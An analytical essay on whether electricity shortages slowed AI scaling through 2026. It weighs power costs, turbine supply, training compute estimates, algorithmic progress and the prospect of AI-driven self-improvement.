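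Companies could also split a training run across sites, as Patel suggested to Zuckerberg in 2024. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the simplest version, in which each site processes part of every batch of data and the sites combine their results before updating the model. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites. But it expected companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, and they are now doing so.

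### Can money buy power?

CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on expanding US computing capacity. New data centers in Northern Virginia, the country's largest hub, have faced waits of up to seven years for a grid connection. The technology analyst Rui Ma said after touring Chinese AI sites in 2025 that people there took the availability of energy for granted, and Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the "fragile" American grid.

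Epoch AI made the best case that power would not seriously slow AI scaling in its December 2025 article on American power. Its researchers pointed out that US electricity output had stayed flat for decades because demand had not grown. Real prices had hardly moved in twenty years, whereas a shortage would have pushed them up. This also fills in the economics that Mowshowitz mentioned but didn't explain. Their main argument was that companies can pay a large premium for electricity, because the chips in a leading data center cost about ten times as much as the power. They expected power problems to delay construction by months, not years.

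A rough calculation supports them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for a gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion. If the hardware lasts five years, each idle month wastes $500 million. At the electricity rate Patel and Nishball used in 2024, a gigawatt of chips needs about $800 million of electricity a year. Paying triple that rate for a year would cost an extra $1.6 billion, which is worth it if the chips start running a little over three months sooner.

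This shows that one company should be willing to outbid others for a turbine, but not that there are enough turbines for everyone. Epoch AI argued that two of the three main manufacturers, GE Vernova and Siemens, planned to make over 200 GW of them by 2030, while US AI would need perhaps 100 GW. But the companies' stated plans, which come to roughly 250 GW for 2026 through 2030, are for the whole world. US customers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens', and if they get the same shares of the turbines, about 70 GW will go to the United States. Grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak times, which leaves less than 60 GW for all American customers, including those with nothing to do with AI.

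AI companies would then have to outbid other buyers, use other manufacturers or find other sources. Epoch AI thought that solar could add 40 GW over five years and that this, combined with flexible use of the grid, would probably be enough. Its case for 2030 is plausible but depends on several things going well at once, and none of them would supply power to a building finished today.

The IEA's evidence suggests that power is one of several shortages. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines, as well as computer memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Because of these bottlenecks, the agency kept its 2030 forecast close to the previous year's, despite a surge in spending. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* adds that supplies of advanced chips have tightened, and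 that the growing number of planned projects is straining planning and regulatory systems, which delays grid connections and other approvals. A company that gets its power early may still have to wait for chips, although the wait for memory is one to two years, much shorter than for a turbine.

### How Zuckerberg's predictions turned out

Zuckerberg was right that nobody would have a gigawatt data center in 2025. New Carlisle, which had the most computing capacity at the end of that year, had roughly 620 MW of IT power and 750 MW in total. He was also right that a gigawatt data center was only a matter of time, and the first one came about three months later. However, he had described a gigawatt used only to train one model, and there is no sign that anyone has done that. Colossus 2, for instance, serves three users.

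The estimate of "many years of lead time" was too pessimistic for the leading projects. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 each reached a gigawatt within about a year and a half. It was about right for Hyperion, where computing will start four years after land clearing began, and for anyone who needs a new transmission line.

Zuckerberg predicted that companies would run into energy limits before spending stopped being worthwhile, and this has held up well so far. Finished buildings are waiting for electricity while investment keeps rising. The IEA notes that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, mostly data centers, than the world invests in oil and gas production. He was less accurate about the chip shortage, which he thought was easing. Shortages of chip packaging and memory were still holding up construction in 2026.

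Zuckerberg was partly right that money couldn't solve the problem. xAI paid to get a substation in 97 days instead of more than a year, and it rented turbines while others waited for a utility. But it still took 15 months to build what it wanted, and there aren't enough turbines to rent for all its rivals to do the same.

Zuckerberg also said in 2024 that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the power. Outsiders couldn't check that at the time. Two years later, drone footage showed rows of Meta's tents in Ohio dark beside a gas plant that wasn't running yet.

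## Whether power limits slowed AI capabilities

A data center without electricity can't train a model, so the wait for power in Ohio has surely cost Meta something. For a power shortage to slow AI as a whole, its effect has to pass all the way down a chain:

less power → fewer chips running → less compute → slower progress

Limits on power need not slow AI capabilities if something else restricts the supply of chips, if companies get more computing out of the power they have, or if better methods make up for the missing compute.

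### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Power limits could explain the slowdown, because a company without enough electricity to run new chips has a good reason to order fewer.

The timing suggests that power didn't cause the slowdown in sales growth. Sales surged in 2023 because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just come out and Nvidia's new H100 was in high demand. Sixfold growth from a small base couldn't last, and it had ended by 2024, when Zuckerberg still described chips as the recent shortage and power as the next one. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they weren't statistically significant. Nvidia was also between two generations of chips, and shortages of memory and packaging were limiting supply.

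These figures can't rule out a power limit, because they count chips sold rather than chips running. If Musk is right that chips will pile up for lack of electricity, sales will stay strong for a while after the shortage begins. But buyers weren't acting as if they expected a pile-up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next.

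Power needs also grow more slowly than computing. If new chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, 2.5-fold growth in computing takes only 1.8-fold growth in power. The same gap shows up at the largest sites. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, while the record for power has doubled about every ten:

3.3-fold a year ÷ 2.3-fold a year ≈ 1.4

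The gains are larger still for some uses. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic, so a new chip can be a bigger improvement than its FLOP rating suggests. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

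### How much power a leading model needs

Anthropic's chief science officer supplied the most useful evidence on training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. The formula for training compute, run backwards, gives the number of H100s for a run of that size in 100 days at 40% utilization:

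10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 H100s

29,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 41 MW

Cooling brings the figure to 49 MW, still slightly below the 50 to 100 MW that Zuckerberg gave in 2024 for many data centers. Either of Meta's two largest clusters at the time could have completed the run in four to four and a half months.

If training compute had kept to the trend of fourfold growth a year from GPT-4, released in March 2023, a leading model of March 2026 would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 13 times Kaplan's figure. A lack of electricity at one site didn't cause Anthropic's shortfall, since New Carlisle had about 620 MW for computing equipment at the end of 2025.

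The best models may be exceptions to that "most". In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. He roughly guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 and perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next big model. By the same formula, the Fable run needs 87,000 H100s and about 120 MW, which a big data center of 2024 could have supplied. The next run needs about 610 MW, a large part of the capacity of one of the new gigawatt sites. Anthropic has delayed that run by six weeks, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the delay to concern about AI improving itself, not a lack of power.

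The final training run also uses a small part of a developer's computing. Researchers run many experiments to find out which methods work, and customers use the finished models all day. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $140 million. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A power shortage in 2026 therefore mainly reduces the computing available for experiments and customers, whereas Zuckerberg had worried about fitting one giant training run into one site.

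### Getting more from a site

The Effective Altruism Forum author who predicted that fast scaling would end with GPT-5 put the chance at 33%, lower than the headline suggested. The forecast was about the number of chips in the largest training runs. The author wrote that it could fail if developers split runs across sites, if GPT-5 used its hardware more efficiently or turned out smaller than assumed, or if competition pushed companies to build faster. Commenters Nesov and Erich Grunewald persuaded the author that splitting runs was probably a solved problem. A third reply pointed out that Google had already trained its Gemini model across several data centers.

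Splitting a training run across sites is difficult because they have to exchange a lot of data after every training step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, this is about 2 terabytes (16 terabits). A link that carries 10 terabits a second moves this in 1.6 seconds, which is tolerable if each step takes much longer. Sites can also exchange results less often, at some risk to the model's quality. Splitting a run avoids the power limit at any one site, but the sites together still need as much power as a single large one.

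A developer can also do more at the same site. Two years of better chips give about twice the computing per watt. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers adds roughly another 75%, after the loss of some utilization, and training for 200 days instead of 100 doubles the total:

1.4² × 1.75 × 2 ≈ 6.9

150 MW × 6.9 ≈ 1,030 MW

So a 150 MW site with 2026 chips can do a training run that would have taken a gigawatt of H100s in 2024. But the company has to buy the new chips, low-precision numbers can make training unstable, and a model that takes 200 days to train may be out of date when it is finished.

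The forum author allowed for some of this but badly underestimated software. The post assumed that after GPT-5, better methods would improve efficiency 1.7-fold a year, chips would improve 1.3-fold, and slow construction would hold growth in the number of chips to 1.8-fold:

1.7 × 1.3 × 1.8 ≈ 4-fold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) later estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. Combining that figure with the forum author's assumptions about chips and construction gives 14-fold growth, which is within the 6- to 22-fold range the post calculated for the years before the slowdown.

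### Better methods

Ho and colleagues inferred algorithmic progress from benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. If outsiders overestimated the compute behind recent models, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests, the true rate may be higher than sixfold. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities.

Some of his evidence concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI raised the scores with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.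 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning and long chains of thought also take compute, but OpenAI gained more from them than from a better raw model.

Pretraining progress has since sped up as well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the research organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that scores on capability tests did not accelerate nearly as much. Researchers disagree on why. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted a METR employee who thought that much of the acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently rather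 than having more of it.

These rates allow a rough estimate of what would happen if power stopped growing. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With sixfold annual algorithmic progress, effective compute grows about 30-fold a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute has tended to improve capabilities by a roughly similar amount, so the table compares logarithms.

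| | Growth in training compute | Growth from better methods | Growth in effective compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5-fold | 6-fold | 30-fold | 100% |
| No new power, chips still improve | 1.4-fold | 6-fold | 8.4-fold | 63% |
| Same, with algorithmic progress half as fast | 1.4-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.4-fold | 36% |

The last row is included because better methods come partly from experiments, which need chips. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress, but lists compute for experiments as one of the inputs. Some methods also give large gains only in big runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with an invented example of a technique that gives a 1.1-fold gain in a small run and a fourfold gain in one 100,000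 times larger. If many techniques are like that, a freeze on power would also slow algorithmic progress somewhat.

### GPT-5 and what followed

Mowshowitz had wanted to use GPT-5 as a test, but it was the in-between result that he had warned would settle little. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, written when the model came out in August 2025, he called it "a good, but not great, model" and teased OpenAI for presenting it as something enormous. By the end of the series, in *GPT-5s Are Alive: Synthesis*, he considered the version that reasons before answering a substantial upgrade over o3, mostly because it made fewer things up. The fast version was not much better than GPT-4o.

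Mowshowitz thought that people who concluded AI was hitting a wall were plainly wrong. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he insisted that American AI, including OpenAI, was making rapid progress. He quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who judged the improvement from April 2024 to April 2025 bigger than that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People who compared GPT-5 with o3, which was only a few months old, were looking at just one step in a rapid series.

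The scores since then support him. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% in May 2025. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, an ARC Prize result that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. One benchmark can exaggerate progress, especially one that every lab wants to beat, and this increase doesn't mean that models became 32 times more capable.

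Broader measures also show progress speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, the month Zuckerberg warned about energy. A later analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, about twofold, and that Anthropic did so later. On either account, companies gained a lot from a new way of training during the same two years they were struggling to find power. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index in November 2025, and a year later Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174.

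### Would more power have helped?

Rapid progress doesn't prove that power limits had no effect, because progress might have been faster without them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's own trend. Google DeepMind's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), credited more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Mythos may be a similar case. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. He adds that a company can't keep making increases of that size.

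Customers would also have used extra capacity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When chips are scarce, using more of them to serve customers leaves fewer for research.

The three sites that have reached a gigawatt were two to four months late compared with Epoch AI's forecast. If a power shortage delayed all training compute by three months, and that compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run at any moment would be a third smaller than it would have been. At 30-fold annual growth in effective compute, making up that difference takes about six weeks, so that is how far a steady three-month construction delay would set AI back, as long as algorithmic progress didn't suffer. The setback would grow only if the delays did, which might happen if more sites end up waiting like Hyperion.

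This calculation compares the sites with their owners' plans, which were based on the power the owners expected to get. Without that limit they might have planned much bigger sites, as Zuckerberg said Meta would. No one knows how much that would have added, because shortages of memory and packaging would have limited the companies next.

### Timelines and the runaway argument

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level, such as matching people at most work. At the rates in the table, a milestone two years away would take about 3.2 years if power stopped growing tomorrow, or 5.5 years if algorithmic progress also fell by half. But the record for power at a single site still more than doubles every year, so power alone gives little reason to move timelines by more than a few months.

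Zuckerberg's argument against a runaway is weaker than his forecast about construction. He reasoned that AI can't improve explosively because chips and energy take years to arrive. But if models improve mainly through better methods, AI that is good at finding those methods could speed up its own development on chips that are already running. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that progress could accelerate as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that further post-training alone could turn one of today's raw models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build something smarter.

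No such runaway has happened yet. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods make a software-driven explosion less likely, but he guesses that the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, at close to their current scale.

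AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so physical limits apply to them too. Epoch AI estimates that coding-agent use by OpenAI's staff researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in its latest measured year, so OpenAI would run out of chips long before the year ended. Zuckerberg is right that hardware would stop growth like that, but only after AI had taken over a large share of the company's computing, and the models could improve a lot before then.
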